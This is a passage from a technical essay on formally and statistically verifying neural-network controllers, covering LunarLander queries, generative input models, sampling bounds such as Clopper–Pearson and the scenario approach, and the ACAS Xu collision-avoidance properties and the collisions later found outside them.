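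Zangooei and colleagues avoid labelling by comparing the controller with itself. Pensieve, a learned controller for video streaming, chooses one of six bitrates from 25 input values. If the measured network speed rises and nothing else changes, the chosen bitrate should not fall. For each pair of bitrates that would break this rule, they query whether some state leads to the first bitrate while the same state with a higher measured network speed leads to the second. If a fall of even one level counts as a violation, there are 15 such pairs.

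These queries have the same meaning anywhere in the state space, so even a randomly drawn box would give a useful answer. A SAT result means that the controller lowers the video quality because the network improved. But such rules cover only part of what matters. Zangooei and colleagues note that a controller that always gives the same output passes them trivially. In LunarLander, such a controller would pass even though it crashes the lander.

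Defining many real dangers requires a judgment about particular actions. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) includes such a rule for a rocket-landing controller. When the rocket tilts between 6 and 20 degrees to one side, and its rate of turning, previous engine angle and previous side thrust are all zero or positive, the controller has to output a positive engine angle or a positive side thrust. If zero is in the middle of each range, a random box overlaps the region defined by the last three state conditions 42 percent of the time, so this region isn't especially hard to hit. But only someone who understands the rocket could specify which outputs are wrong there.

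### Which boxes contain impossible states?

Many random boxes contain states that can't occur. A LunarLander episode ends when the horizontal position reaches 1 in either direction, but the declared range extends to 2.5. A random horizontal interval lies entirely outside the playable part 18 percent of the time (this would have been 5.6 percent under version 2's narrower range). A quarter of the vertical intervals lie wholly below the level of the pad, which the craft can reach only if the surrounding ground dips. At least one of these two conditions affects 38 percent of boxes. Other boxes combine values that are each possible but can't occur together, such as a leg touching the ground while the craft is far above it.

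Impossible states affect UNSAT and SAT answers differently. An UNSAT proof for a box that mixes possible and impossible states still holds for the possible ones. Zangooei and colleagues make this point about unusual input combinations, and add that an engineer can narrow the bounds if a counterexample is uncommon or harmless. If every state in the box is impossible, an UNSAT answer is still correct but has no practical use. A SAT answer may rest entirely on a witness that no flight could reach.

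Marzari and colleagues describe a harder version of the problem for controllers with memory. These controllers' behaviour depends on an internal state built up from past inputs, and the standard approximations include internal states that no real history could produce. A solver can therefore return a false counterexample even when the current input is ordinary.

### Can a model of realistic inputs exclude them?

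For images, nobody can write down the realistic inputs as bounds on pixels, so researchers have tried learning them from data. Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, use a generative model, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a new image resembling its training data. They attach it in front of the network under test and let the solver vary the short list instead of the pixels. The query becomes:

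Is there a z in Z such that f(M(z)) is in Y?

Here M is the generative model and Z is a box of values for the short list. Existing solvers can handle the combined network if it uses operations they support. Running any witness z through M once produces a full image.

Toledo and colleagues tested this on a small network that classifies pictures of clothing, with 20 properties and seven verification or falsification tools. To judge how realistic each counterexample was, they measured how well a separate, larger generative model could reconstruct it. The median similarity between a counterexample and its reconstruction was under 0.1 without the input model and above 0.6 with it. Most of the counterexamples found without the input model looked like noise, while many of those found with it resembled boots, trousers or sandals. The number of counterexamples fell only moderately; the search method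 DeepFool, for instance, found 74 without the input model and 56 with it.

The input model also let the solver nnenum prove 25 cases on the restricted inputs, counting repeated runs of the same properties. These proofs cover only images the model can produce. The model used here had only two numbers in its short list, so those images lie on a two-dimensional surface inside a space with hundreds of dimensions. The proofs guarantee nothing about a real photograph slightly off that surface. Toledo and colleagues call for further work to ensure that the model represents the real inputs faithfully.

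Their results for DroNet, which steers a drone from camera images, show how much depends on the choice of model. The properties require the drone to avoid sharp turns when the predicted probability of collision is low. Toledo and colleagues ran one search method five times on each of ten properties:

| Input model | Violations found | Properties violated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 10 |
| Variational autoencoder | 28 | 6 |
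| Generative adversarial network | 9 | 2 |

The two learned models use different training methods, and they disagree about most of the violated properties. Either the first model lets in unrealistic images or the second leaves out realistic ones, and these counts can't show which. Both models produced counterexamples much closer to real images, scoring at least 0.42 on the similarity measure compared with at most 0.11 without a model, though that measure relies on another learned model.

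A box of fixed width also covers less of the probability as the short list gets longer, so the box has to grow to keep the same coverage. If each number in the list follows a standard normal distribution, a box from −3 to 3 contains 99.5 percent of the probability for two numbers, but only 25 percent for 512, the length used for DroNet.

In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) give the user more direct control over how typical the inputs have to be. Their model is reversible, so every image corresponds to exactly one list of numbers and has a computable probability density. They design it so that the most typical 1 percent of inputs, or any other chosen share, corresponds to a simple shape that solvers can process. In a test on small images of handwritten digits, they used a solver to look for cases where a classifier recognized a digit with low confidence. The solver returned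 noise without the model, but recognizable sevens and eights when the search was limited to the most typical 1 percent.

Verification can still take a long time. Abu Zaid and colleagues compared Marabou with ERAN, a tool that computes approximate bounds, on properties that were true. As they enlarged the set of inputs, Marabou reached its 200-second limit on a case that ERAN proved in 20 milliseconds. These proofs covered only part of the most typical 1 percent of inputs, because ERAN couldn't represent the whole set in the form they used.

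Restricting queries to typical states is also risky for controllers. Marzari and colleagues note that a controller influences which states it encounters. A skilled lander rarely turns over, so a model trained on its flights would assign almost no probability to an upside-down craft, even though a gust of wind or a failed engine could still flip it. The restriction would therefore make the neglect of extreme combinations worse. VeriFlow can instead select unusual inputs. Abu Zaid and colleagues excluded the most extreme 1 percent of the distribution and used VeriFlow to search the next 9 percent. But a model's training data contains few examples from that region, so the model is least reliable where the dangerous states are likely to be.

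LunarLander has only eight state variables, which makes it easier for an engineer to exclude impossible states by hand. The engineer can limit the horizontal position to values between −1 and 1, set each leg contact to 0 or 1, and forbid ground contact above a certain height. These rules remove many meaningless boxes without removing rare but possible ones. Such rules are harder to write for a walking robot with 17 variables, because the possible combinations of joint angles and speeds depend on the robot's body and its contact with the ground.

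## What follows if every sampled query passes?

A long series of random queries can all return UNSAT only if someone has chosen the action sets carefully. If a program draws LunarLander's action sets uniformly, each set has an 8 in 15 chance of including the action the controller takes in a given state. Each query therefore has at least a 53 percent chance of returning SAT, whether the controller is good or bad, and 500 UNSAT answers in a row are practically impossible.

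The calculations below therefore fix the action set and randomise only the state box. For the upside-down craft, the program would keep the original query's action set and draw boxes inside that query's region, so UNSAT is always the desired answer.

### The bound for a clean record

Let p be the probability that a newly drawn query returns SAT. If the draws are independent, N queries all return UNSAT with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for p gives

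p = 1 − δ^(1/N)

If n independently sampled queries all pass, then with confidence 1 − δ, a new query from the same distribution returns SAT with probability at most 1 − δ^(1/n). If the true probability were higher, the chance of all n queries passing would be below δ. For 500 queries and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.6 percent.

The 95 percent describes the test procedure. If p is above 0.6 percent, fewer than one in twenty samples of 500 queries would contain no failures. The 95 percent isn't the probability that this controller meets the limit, which would also depend on how likely it was to do so before the test.

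If k of the queries return SAT, the Clopper–Pearson method extends the same reasoning. Its upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer SAT answers have probability δ:

| SAT answers among 500 | Observed share | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.95% |
| 5 | 1% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 2% | 3.4% |

The full interval also has a lower limit, found the same way from the probability of k or more SAT answers, with δ split between the two limits.

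The limit holds only if every query drawn is counted, and a query that runs out of time is counted as SAT. Kohler and colleagues discarded their SAT answers, so the formula does not apply to the queries they kept.

Retraining a controller until it passes also weakens the result. An engineer who allows ten attempts, each with 500 new queries, has ten chances of a lucky pass. Dividing δ by ten corrects for this and raises the limit from 0.6 to 1.05 percent. Reusing the old queries is worse, because the engineer has already repaired the controller on those boxes.

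### From queries to states and accidents

A limit on the share of queries that return SAT also limits the share of states that are unsafe, but only weakly. When two random end points set each variable's range, the first end points drawn for all the variables form a uniformly random state, which the box always contains. If the unsafe region fills a share v of the space from which the boxes are drawn, a query therefore returns SAT with probability at least v. Five hundred passing queries limit v to 0.6 percent.

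But 500 tests at single random states give the same limit on v if none finds a violation. At the speeds assumed earlier, 50 million tests take as long as 500 queries, and if none of those tests finds a violation, the limit on v is 0.000006 percent. Random queries are therefore an inefficient way to estimate the size of the unsafe region.

Neither figure is an accident rate. Suppose a lander chooses a wrong action whenever its speed, scaled from 0 to 1, exceeds 0.99. In calm weather, one flight in 1,000 reaches such speeds and crashes. Each flight has 200 decisions, and a flight that crashes spends 20 of them above 0.99, so one recorded speed in 10,000 is that high. Two researchers test this controller with random speed intervals, one drawing the endpoints uniformly and the other drawing them from the recorded speeds.

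| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| SAT answers, uniform end points | 2% of queries |
| SAT answers, end points from recorded speeds | 0.02% of queries |
| Crashes in calm weather | 0.1% of flights |
| Crashes in a windy place where one flight in 20 gets too fast | 5% of flights |

The second researcher has a 90 percent chance of getting 500 UNSAT answers and would then correctly report a limit of 0.6 percent, although 5 percent of flights in the windy place crash. The accident rate could also be zero if the wrong action did no harm or if the craft never flew that fast. The reported limit depends on the query distribution, not on the physics and weather that determine the accident rate.

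### Counting whole runs

Estimating an accident rate requires sampling whole runs, each of which starts from a randomly drawn state, includes random disturbances and ends in success or failure. The formula stays the same, but p is now the probability that a run fails. After 500 independent landings without a crash, the crash probability per landing is at most 0.6 percent with 95 percent confidence. This bound describes actual operation, but it is not very reassuring, because a controller with a crash probability exactly at the limit has a 95 percent chance of at least one crash in its next 500 landings.

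In *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022) gave each run a score instead of a pass or fail. The score is positive if the run met its requirements, and its size shows by how much. They simulated three small robots that had to reach random goals within 30 seconds without coming too close to one another. The worst of 500 runs scored 0.0103, just above zero. By the formula above, we can be 99.9999 percent confident that at least 97.25 percent of all runs score no lower than that. In 20,000 further runs, 0.13 percent scored lower.

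The limit held in all 50 repetitions of the procedure with three robots and all 50 with six. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of state variables, which is an advantage over methods that divide up the state space. This is possible because the guarantee covers only the share of runs that fail, not where in the state space the remaining failures are.

The runs have to be independent, and it is easy to count too many samples. Akella and Ames (2022), in *A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verify Safety-Critical Systems*, simulated 100 runs of 100 steps each and treated the 10,000 steps as separate samples. This gave an upper limit of 0.14 percent on the probability of an unsafe run, at 99.9999 percent confidence. But steps from the same run depend heavily on one another, and counting only the 100 runs gives a limit of 13 percent at the same confidence. The 100 runs therefore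 didn't establish the 0.14 percent limit, although it was correct for this simulator, since a check with 50,000 further simulated runs put the true rate close to zero.

### The scenario approach

So far, the controller and the property were fixed before sampling. Engineers often also want to fit something to the sample, such as a region in which the system stays. The fitted object then looks better on the sample than on new data, and the bound has to account for this difference.

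The scenario approach, developed by Marco Campi, Simone Garatti and others, does this for optimisation problems with a constraint for every possible scenario. It draws N scenarios at random, solves the problem with only those N constraints, and limits the probability V that the solution violates the constraint of a new scenario. For a problem with d unknowns,

P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, d − 1

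where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. With one unknown, the right-hand side is (1 − ε)ᴺ, the formula for a clean record. With d unknowns, it is the Clopper–Pearson formula for d − 1 failures. Fitting ten unknowns to 500 scenarios therefore costs as much as nine SAT answers, and raises the limit at 95 percent confidence from 0.6 to 3.1 percent.

The theorem assumes independent scenarios from one fixed distribution, a unique solution for every sample, and convexity, which roughly means that any blend of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable. According to *SPoRt* (2025), statistical learning theory offers bounds based on the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of functions is, but the VC dimension is difficult to compute for general optimisation problems. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2026) use a version of the scenario approach that doesn't need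 convexity and whose bounds need not grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

### Probably approximate safety

*PAS* (Singh and Easwaran, 2024) applies the scenario approach to learned controllers. The method needs only a simulator that returns a cost at each step. A run counts as safe if its total cost, with later costs discounted, stays below a threshold. The method runs the controller N times, removes the k runs that exceed the threshold, and fits a linear function of the state, called a barrier certificate, to the rest. The region where this function is zero or more should contain all the starting states, and a run inside it should never leave.

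Removing runs after seeing them gives the fit more freedom, so Singh and Easwaran use a version of the theorem that allows for it. The condition becomes

C(k + d − 1, k) · Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, summed over i = 0, …, k + d − 1

From this they take a simpler formula for the limit:

ε = (k + L + √(L² + 2kL)) / N, with L = ln(1/δ)

They ran each controller 10,000 times and set the confidence at 99.999 percent. On each of three tasks, they compared a briefly trained controller with one trained for longer. These are the guaranteed probabilities of a safe run, for a cost threshold of 20:

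| Task | Short training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation around an unsafe area | 33.3% | 99.7% |
| Mountain car | 30.3% | 82.4% |
| Pole balancing | 14.1% | 98.4% |

The formula can't give more than 99.77 percent for this sample size, even if no runs are unsafe, so the best controller came close to the maximum. The exact formula for zero unsafe runs would give 99.88 percent.

"Safe" has a weak meaning here. On the navigation task, each step in the unsafe area adds a penalty of 10, so a run can take two steps there and still count as safe. The fitted region for the better navigation controller includes 2,431 recorded states inside the unsafe area.

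The percentages also depend only on N, k and δ, not on the fitted region. As statements about whole runs, they require independent runs but not convexity. The claim about the region is less secure. Whether a run meets the cost limit depends on which of its states lie inside the region, and that set changes in jumps as the boundary moves. If the threshold allows some unsafe steps, the constraint is generally not convex, so the theorem doesn't clearly apply.

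In a sequel, *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) fit two regions, one cautious and one generous, and retrain the controller from starting states that lead into the gap between them. With 1,000 runs at 99.9 percent confidence, they first bounded a four-legged robot's probability of a violation between 11 and 41 percent. After retraining, the bounds were 9 and 18 percent. The first interval is much wider than sampling error alone would explain, since 200 failures in 1,000 runs would give a Clopper–Pearson interval of about 16 to 24 percent at that confidence.

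### Certificates for a controller nobody can open

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) considers a buyer who can only send states to a vendor's controller and observe its actions. No solver can answer a verification query for this buyer, because a solver needs the network's weights. The paper's procedure instead runs the controller and counts a run as a failure if it misses its goal or its total safety cost exceeds a budget. Counting both prevents a controller from looking safe because its runs end early, or capable because it ignores the safety limit. One controller for a simulated car reached its goal in all 10,000 runs but exceeded the safety budget in 19.5 percent of them.

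Each controller ran 10,000 times in each of nine settings of sensor and action noise. If each setting's upper limit had 90 percent confidence, at least one of the nine could easily be wrong. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of statements, which raises the confidence of each limit to 98.9 percent so that all nine hold together with at least 90 percent confidence. A controller passes in a setting if its upper limit there is at most 5 percent.

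One controller, trained with a penalty for unsafe behaviour, failed in 81 of 10,000 noise-free runs on a four-legged robot, or 0.81 percent. Its certified upper limit is 1.04 percent (0.94 percent without the correction). None of the 81 failures involved the safety budget, and the upper limit for safety failures alone is 0.04 percent. A controller trained by the same method for the car failed in 4.6 percent of runs, which is below the 5 percent threshold, but it didn't pass because its upper limit is 5.1 percent.

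The correction covers nine settings for one controller and one type of noise. The study contains dozens of such groups, and up to one in ten could include a limit that is too low. The certificates also depend on the safety budget. For the penalty-trained controller on the four-legged robot, under small bounded disturbances, the average upper limit is 3.2 percent with a budget of 100 but 80 percent with a budget of 25.

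### The price of rare failures

To see an event of probability p at least once with 95 percent confidence, one needs about 3/p samples, since ln(1/0.05) is almost exactly 3. The table shows the cost for queries that take a tenth of a second, and for robot runs of 15 seconds, the length of Akella and Ames's runs on a real four-legged robot:

| Probability of failure | Samples needed | Time for queries | Time for robot runs |
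|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 30 seconds | 75 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5 minutes | 12 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 3.5 days | 1.4 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 9.5 years | 1,400 years |

Raising confidence from 95 to 99.9999 percent takes only 4.6 times as many samples, while each tenfold reduction in p takes ten times as many. A very high confidence level, such as the 99.999 percent in PAS, therefore doesn't mean that a method can detect very rare failures.

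A few failures also increase the number of runs needed. GS and colleagues calculate that 45 runs are enough to certify a failure rate below 5 percent at 90 percent confidence if none fails. With one failure it takes 77 runs, and with ten it takes 306. Running simulations in parallel saves time, and other methods sample rare failures more often and correct for this afterwards.

### When the conditions change

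An UNSAT answer still holds if conditions change, because it covers every state in its box, however often that state occurs. The statistical limits apply only to new draws from the same distribution, and Prashant and Easwaran explicitly assume that the sampled runs represent the runs in deployment.

GS and colleagues tested a penalty-trained controller on a task where a simple robot has to reach a goal. Without noise, it failed in 2.9 percent of runs, below the certified limit of 3.3 percent. Random sensor noise at a level of 0.05 raised the failure rate to 38.9 percent, but with action noise at twice that level the rate was 3.0 percent. The noise-free runs did not show that the controller would tolerate action noise but not sensor noise.

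Akella and Ames found a smaller gap between simulated and real robots. All 100 simulated runs kept the required distance between the robots, but one of 100 runs with real robots didn't. One failure in 100 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 4.7 percent at 95 percent confidence.

A limit on the failure probability in the simulator can carry over to reality if we know how far the conditions can shift. If no type of run becomes more than ten times as frequent, the failure probability can't exceed ten times the old limit, so a limit of 0.6 percent becomes 6 percent. But no such factor exists for runs that are impossible in the simulator and happen in reality.

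*Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the distance between simulated and real runs. If a real run never strays more than Δ from the corresponding simulated run, its safety margin shrinks by at most Δ. Suppose 99 percent of simulated drives keep at least 1 metre from the wall, and real drives stay within 0.4 metres of the simulated ones. Then 99 percent of real drives keep at least 0.6 metres away. This method requires a measured margin for each run, not just a count of passes and failures.

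Δ is hard to find. One method calculates a bound from limits on how much the system and the controller can amplify an error, but this bound can grow very quickly. If each step enlarges the error by 10 percent and adds a new millimetre, the bound after 100 steps is 138 metres. If the system provably damps out differences, the bound doesn't grow with time, but few learned controllers come with such a proof. The remaining option is to estimate Δ from pairs of simulated and real runs, but Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with the real runs could compute the real system's risk directly from them.

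## Why is it hard to write a list of queries that covers every risk?

Handwritten queries avoid one weakness of random queries, because each one concerns an action that somebody considers wrong. But engineers still need to know when the list is long enough. The best-known list for a learned controller has ten queries, and researchers later found collisions that none of them covers.

### The ten properties of ACAS Xu

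ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early version stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, too much for typical aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks to replace it. Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading relative to one's own aircraft, and the two speeds. The system chooses a network based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The network scores five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is needed. The other four are weak turns (1.5 degrees per second) and strong turns (3 degrees per second) to the left or right.

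Guy Katz and co-workers wrote the ten properties for *Reluplex* (2017), to try out their solver on a realistic system. Two of them, Julian and Kochenderfer, had also worked on the networks, so the list comes from people who knew the system well. They looked for unnecessary turns, for stray advisories in regions where the advice should be uniform, and for strong turns when the aircraft are still far from losing their vertical separation. They don't describe any procedure for deriving the list from the ways in which two aircraft can collide. Three of the properties are as follows, with distances in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians, measured counterclockwise:

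| | Property 1 | Property 3 | Property 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | at least 55,947.691 | 1,500 to 1,800 | 250 to 400 |
| Direction of intruder | any | −0.06 to 0.06 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Relative heading | any | at least 3.10 | −3.141592 to −3.136592 |
| Own speed | at least 1,145 | at least 980 | 100 to 400 |
| Intruder's speed | at most 60 | at least 960 | 0 to 400 |
| Required output | "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | "clear of conflict" is not the best advisory | "strong right" is the best advisory |
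| Result | holds on 41 networks, 4 timeouts | holds on all 42 networks tested | holds on the one network tested |

Property 1 guards against needless alarms about a distant, slow aircraft. Property 3 requires a turn when an intruder approaches head-on, and property 5 requires a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left.

Property 2 uses the same input ranges as property 1 and requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and co-workers judged this acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. When property 8 failed, they treated the counterexample as a real fault because it contradicted the lookup table. A failed property can therefore mean that either the network or the property is wrong, and the solver's output doesn't show which.

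The boxes are also small. Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of a network's input range. It leaves out half of the nearly head-on encounters because the relative heading jumps from π to −π when the aircraft point in exactly opposite directions. Requiring a heading of at least 3.10 radians includes intruders whose heading is up to 2.4 degrees to one side of exactly opposite, but excludes their mirror images. When the aircraft's own speed is below 980 feet per second (about 1,075 km/h), no property applies to 40 of the 45 networks.

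Even so, the benchmark still consists of the original ten properties, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). The first four apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which gives the 186 queries mentioned earlier.

### Three rules for a heating controller

An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, wrote a shorter list with much wider coverage. Their controller is a decision tree that sets a building's heating and cooling targets every 15 minutes. Let s be the room temperature, d the weather and the number of occupants, and f(s, d) the chosen target. In winter, the comfort range is 20 to 23.5 °C. During occupied hours, the rules are:

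- If s is above 23.5, then f(s, d) must be below s.
- If s is below 20, then f(s, d) must be above s.
- If s is within the range, the probability that the room stays there must exceed a threshold chosen by the building manager.

An and colleagues based these rules on their knowledge of heating systems. The first two cover every uncomfortable temperature in any weather, so they don't have the kind of gaps found in the ACAS Xu list. But they require very little. If the room is at 14 degrees, a target of 15 passes. An and colleagues chose not to require more because a strong correction can overshoot. When a room is half a degree too warm and the weather is cooling it quickly, the lowest target could leave it too cold 15 minutes later.

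Checking against the rules still revealed faults in the tree for Tucson, where 88 of 1,646 leaves set the target too low for a cold room. The verification algorithm reset each of these targets to the middle of the comfort range. The tree for Pittsburgh had no such faults.

The third rule is only probabilistic because the right target for a room that is already comfortable depends on later weather and decisions, so nobody could write it down. Using a learned model of the building, An and colleagues estimated a 94.6 percent probability in Pittsburgh, and 95.1 percent in Tucson, that a comfortable room would still be comfortable one step later. They argued that looking one step ahead is equivalent to looking any number of steps ahead, but this is true only if every state passes, because the room then never leaves the comfortable range. At Pittsburgh's 5.4 percent failure rate, the room would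 have a 33 percent chance of staying comfortable for five hours if failures were independent. Real failures probably cluster, which would make that chance higher, but a one-step check can't show by how much.

### Collisions outside the list

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) tested whether the 45 networks prevent collisions. It made favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, constant speeds, an intruder that flies straight, and an aircraft that follows every advisory exactly and immediately. Each encounter starts with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. It ends in a near mid-air collision if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

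Bak and Tran searched backwards from the collisions. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) explains the principle: a system is safe if its starting state is not among the states that can lead to the obstacle. Bak and Tran divided the collision states into 1,267,200 pieces by position, heading, speeds, last advisory and whether the altitudes were converging. For each piece, the search goes as follows:

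1. Run the physics back by one second. The last advisory fixes the turn rate, so this gives exactly the states that could have come before.
2. Round those states to a grid and run the network on each grid point. Keep only the states where the network really gives that advisory.
3. Repeat until no states remain, or until the aircraft are out of range of each other, which means that a complete path to a collision exists.

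Rounding makes the number of network runs finite, but it slightly changes the controller. Bak and Tran therefore replayed each path on the original networks and refined the grid if the collision disappeared.

The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran describe four in detail:

| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The aircraft turns as soon as the intruder is in range, but they still pass within 309 feet |
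| 114 | 1,100 | The aircraft is clear of the intruder's path, and the advisories turn it back in |
| 964 | 1,198 | The system keeps advising right turns until the end, at 498.5 feet |
| 111 | 390 | The advice switches from weak left to strong right 17 seconds before the end |

None of the states along the first three paths lies in any of the ten boxes. Properties 1 to 4 don't cover the fourth path either, because they all require an own speed of at least 980 feet per second. Those four properties make up 180 of the 186 competition queries. Bak and Tran proved that the rounded version of the system has no collisions at own speeds from 1,000 to 1,200, so the list concentrates on the speeds at which the system has the fewest problems. Katz and co-workers never presented their list as complete.

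Collisions were rare in random simulation. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each, with starting states drawn uniformly from the operating range. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average, or one in 88,000 encounters. With converging altitudes, the average was 0.07 per batch, or one in 21 million. The simulations also missed the more surprising cases. In the converging-altitude collisions they found, the speed of the own aircraft never exceeded 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964.

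These are not accident rates, because real encounters don't follow a uniform distribution. The result also concerns an early prototype, not a system in service. But it shows that expert knowledge, thousands of solved queries and 1.5 million simulated encounters can all miss a collision that a different method finds in a minute.

Later work has moved towards checking whole encounters. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, added ten closed-loop properties to the benchmark. Sheikhi and Bak (2023) proposed more and used random simulation to estimate how close each one is to the boundary between safe and unsafe, where verification is most interesting. Manzanas Lopez et al. (2025) report on a separate competition for closed-loop systems. People still have to choose the properties and starting states for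 these benchmarks, but a rule such as "never come within 500 feet" needs much less judgment than a rule about a single advisory.

### Danger depends on later decisions

No one-step property was likely to catch the second collision. If the aircraft had flown straight from its starting state, the intruder would have passed about 4,300 feet away. The first weak right turn comes when the intruder is still 54,540 feet behind. One second of turning changes the heading by 1.5 degrees, which moves the aircraft about 160 feet sideways by the time the intruder arrives, so that advisory alone would still leave more than 4,000 feet between them.

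The collision results from 54 right-turn advisories in a row, which together turn the aircraft by 88.5 degrees. An engineer looking at the early decisions one at a time would have no reason to put "weak right" in the action set. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* (Genin, Papusha and colleagues) lists this cumulative effect of many decisions among the main challenges for learned collision avoidance.

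An action that looks dangerous can also turn out to be safe. Firing the main engine while upside down near the ground looks wrong, but a lander may recover if it has enough height left to turn over. Whether the action is dangerous depends on what the controller does next, so retraining can change how dangerous the action is even if the controller still takes it in the same state.

One option is to call an action dangerous only if no later actions could prevent the accident. This definition no longer depends on the controller. But applying it requires a model of the physics, and engineers who have such a model can derive the queries from it.

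### Dangerous regions are rarely boxes

Suppose a lander falls at speed v and its engine can slow it at a constant rate a. It needs a height of v²/(2a) to stop, so it must have its engine on by the time it is that low. If we rescale height h and speed v to run from 0 to 1, the engine must be on wherever h ≤ v², which is a third of the unit square.

The largest single box inside this region covers only 44 percent of it. Cutting the speed range into ten equal strips and fitting a box into each raises the coverage to 86 percent, and a hundred strips raise it to 98.5 percent. The states the boxes miss lie just below the curve, and only they would expose a controller that brakes slightly too late. Taller boxes can cover the whole region, but with ten strips, about 13 percent of their area then lies above the curve, where leaving the engine off is fine, so a SAT answer there may be a false alarm.

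Solvers can handle slanted boundaries and, in some cases, curves, so this limit isn't fundamental. The action set can also depend on the state. The heating rules, for example, compare the target with the current temperature, and a solver can check them by treating the difference as the output. It is harder to find where the boundary lies. For a falling point mass this takes one line of algebra, but nobody has a simple formula for a tilted, spinning craft with three engines.

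Angles cause another problem. In the fourth collision, the advice switched from left to right just as the intruder's direction passed from −π to π. Hardly anything had changed physically, but the network's input had jumped from one end of its range to the other. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision. Someone writing boxes by hand can easily overlook a jump like this, as property 3 shows.

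### Variables the controller doesn't receive

A query can set bounds only on the network's inputs, but the danger may depend on something else. For example, the ACAS Xu networks don't receive the intruder's turn rate. Two encounters can therefore have the same five inputs even though one intruder is flying straight and the other is starting to turn towards the aircraft. The same advisory may be right in one encounter and wrong in the other, and no choice of input bounds can separate them.

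LunarLander's eight state variables don't include wind, and the heating controller has no input for whether a window is open. Engineers can add a sensor and retrain, but they have to think of the missing variable first, and each new variable makes the state space larger.

### No test shows that a list is complete

A program can find some gaps in a list. For ACAS Xu, it could identify which networks have no property that covers low speeds. But covering every state isn't enough if the queries check the wrong actions. Property 7 covers the entire input range of its network but forbids only strong turns, so a network that never advises a turn would pass. A system that always output "clear of conflict" would satisfy six of the ten properties.

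To prove that a list of queries covers every risk, someone would first have to define "every risk" formally. Answering the queries is NP-complete, but even a solver that answered them instantly wouldn't provide that definition. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) makes a related point about correctness in general: if we could write down what a network should do, we probably wouldn't need the network.

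Some safety requirements for controllers are easy to write down, such as "Never come within 500 feet of another aircraft." But that rule doesn't specify how to steer, and the correct action in each state is hard to specify. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) reports that research has therefore concentrated on local robustness (whether small changes to an input alter the output), because it remains well defined even when describing the right behaviour is impractical or impossible.

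### Specifying the whole system instead

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, list specification as one of five main obstacles to proving AI systems correct. Their example is the part of a self-driving car that distinguishes people from other objects, which is hard to specify because nobody has a mathematical definition of a person in a camera image. They suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead, for instance that it keeps a minimum distance from every object while moving.

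Bak and Tran's result supports this advice, since one sentence about distance exposed failures that ten detailed properties had missed. But a statement about the whole system needs a model of its surroundings, which Seshia and colleagues list as another of the five obstacles. They write that in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to name all the relevant variables. A model that allows too much behaviour produces false alarms, and a proof doesn't cover any behaviour the model leaves out. Bak and Tran's proof for fast aircraft, for example, doesn't cover an intruder that turns.

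The tools must also be able to express such statements. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) criticises the mainstream specification languages because they handle only one network at a time, while a single ACAS Xu encounter can involve many of the system's 45 networks.

For individual components, Seshia and colleagues suggest specification mining, in which a program infers likely rules from recorded behaviour. Manganaris and colleagues report that, in robotics, there are too many possible rules to search without outside knowledge, and a finite recording can't show directly what should hold forever. Mined rules are also least reliable for rare, dangerous states, as are the input models trained on typical flights.

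ACAS Xu's networks imitate an existing table, so another option is to use the table itself as the specification. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) do this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* for two simplified versions of the system. They compare the network with the table at every grid point and store a correction wherever the two differ. In the best designs, the network matches at least 97 percent of the entries without corrections. This method doesn't require a list of hazards, but it reproduces any mistake in the table, and agreement at the grid points doesn't guarantee correct behavior between them. It also requires a table to compare against, which most learned controllers don't have.

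### Specifications written by language models

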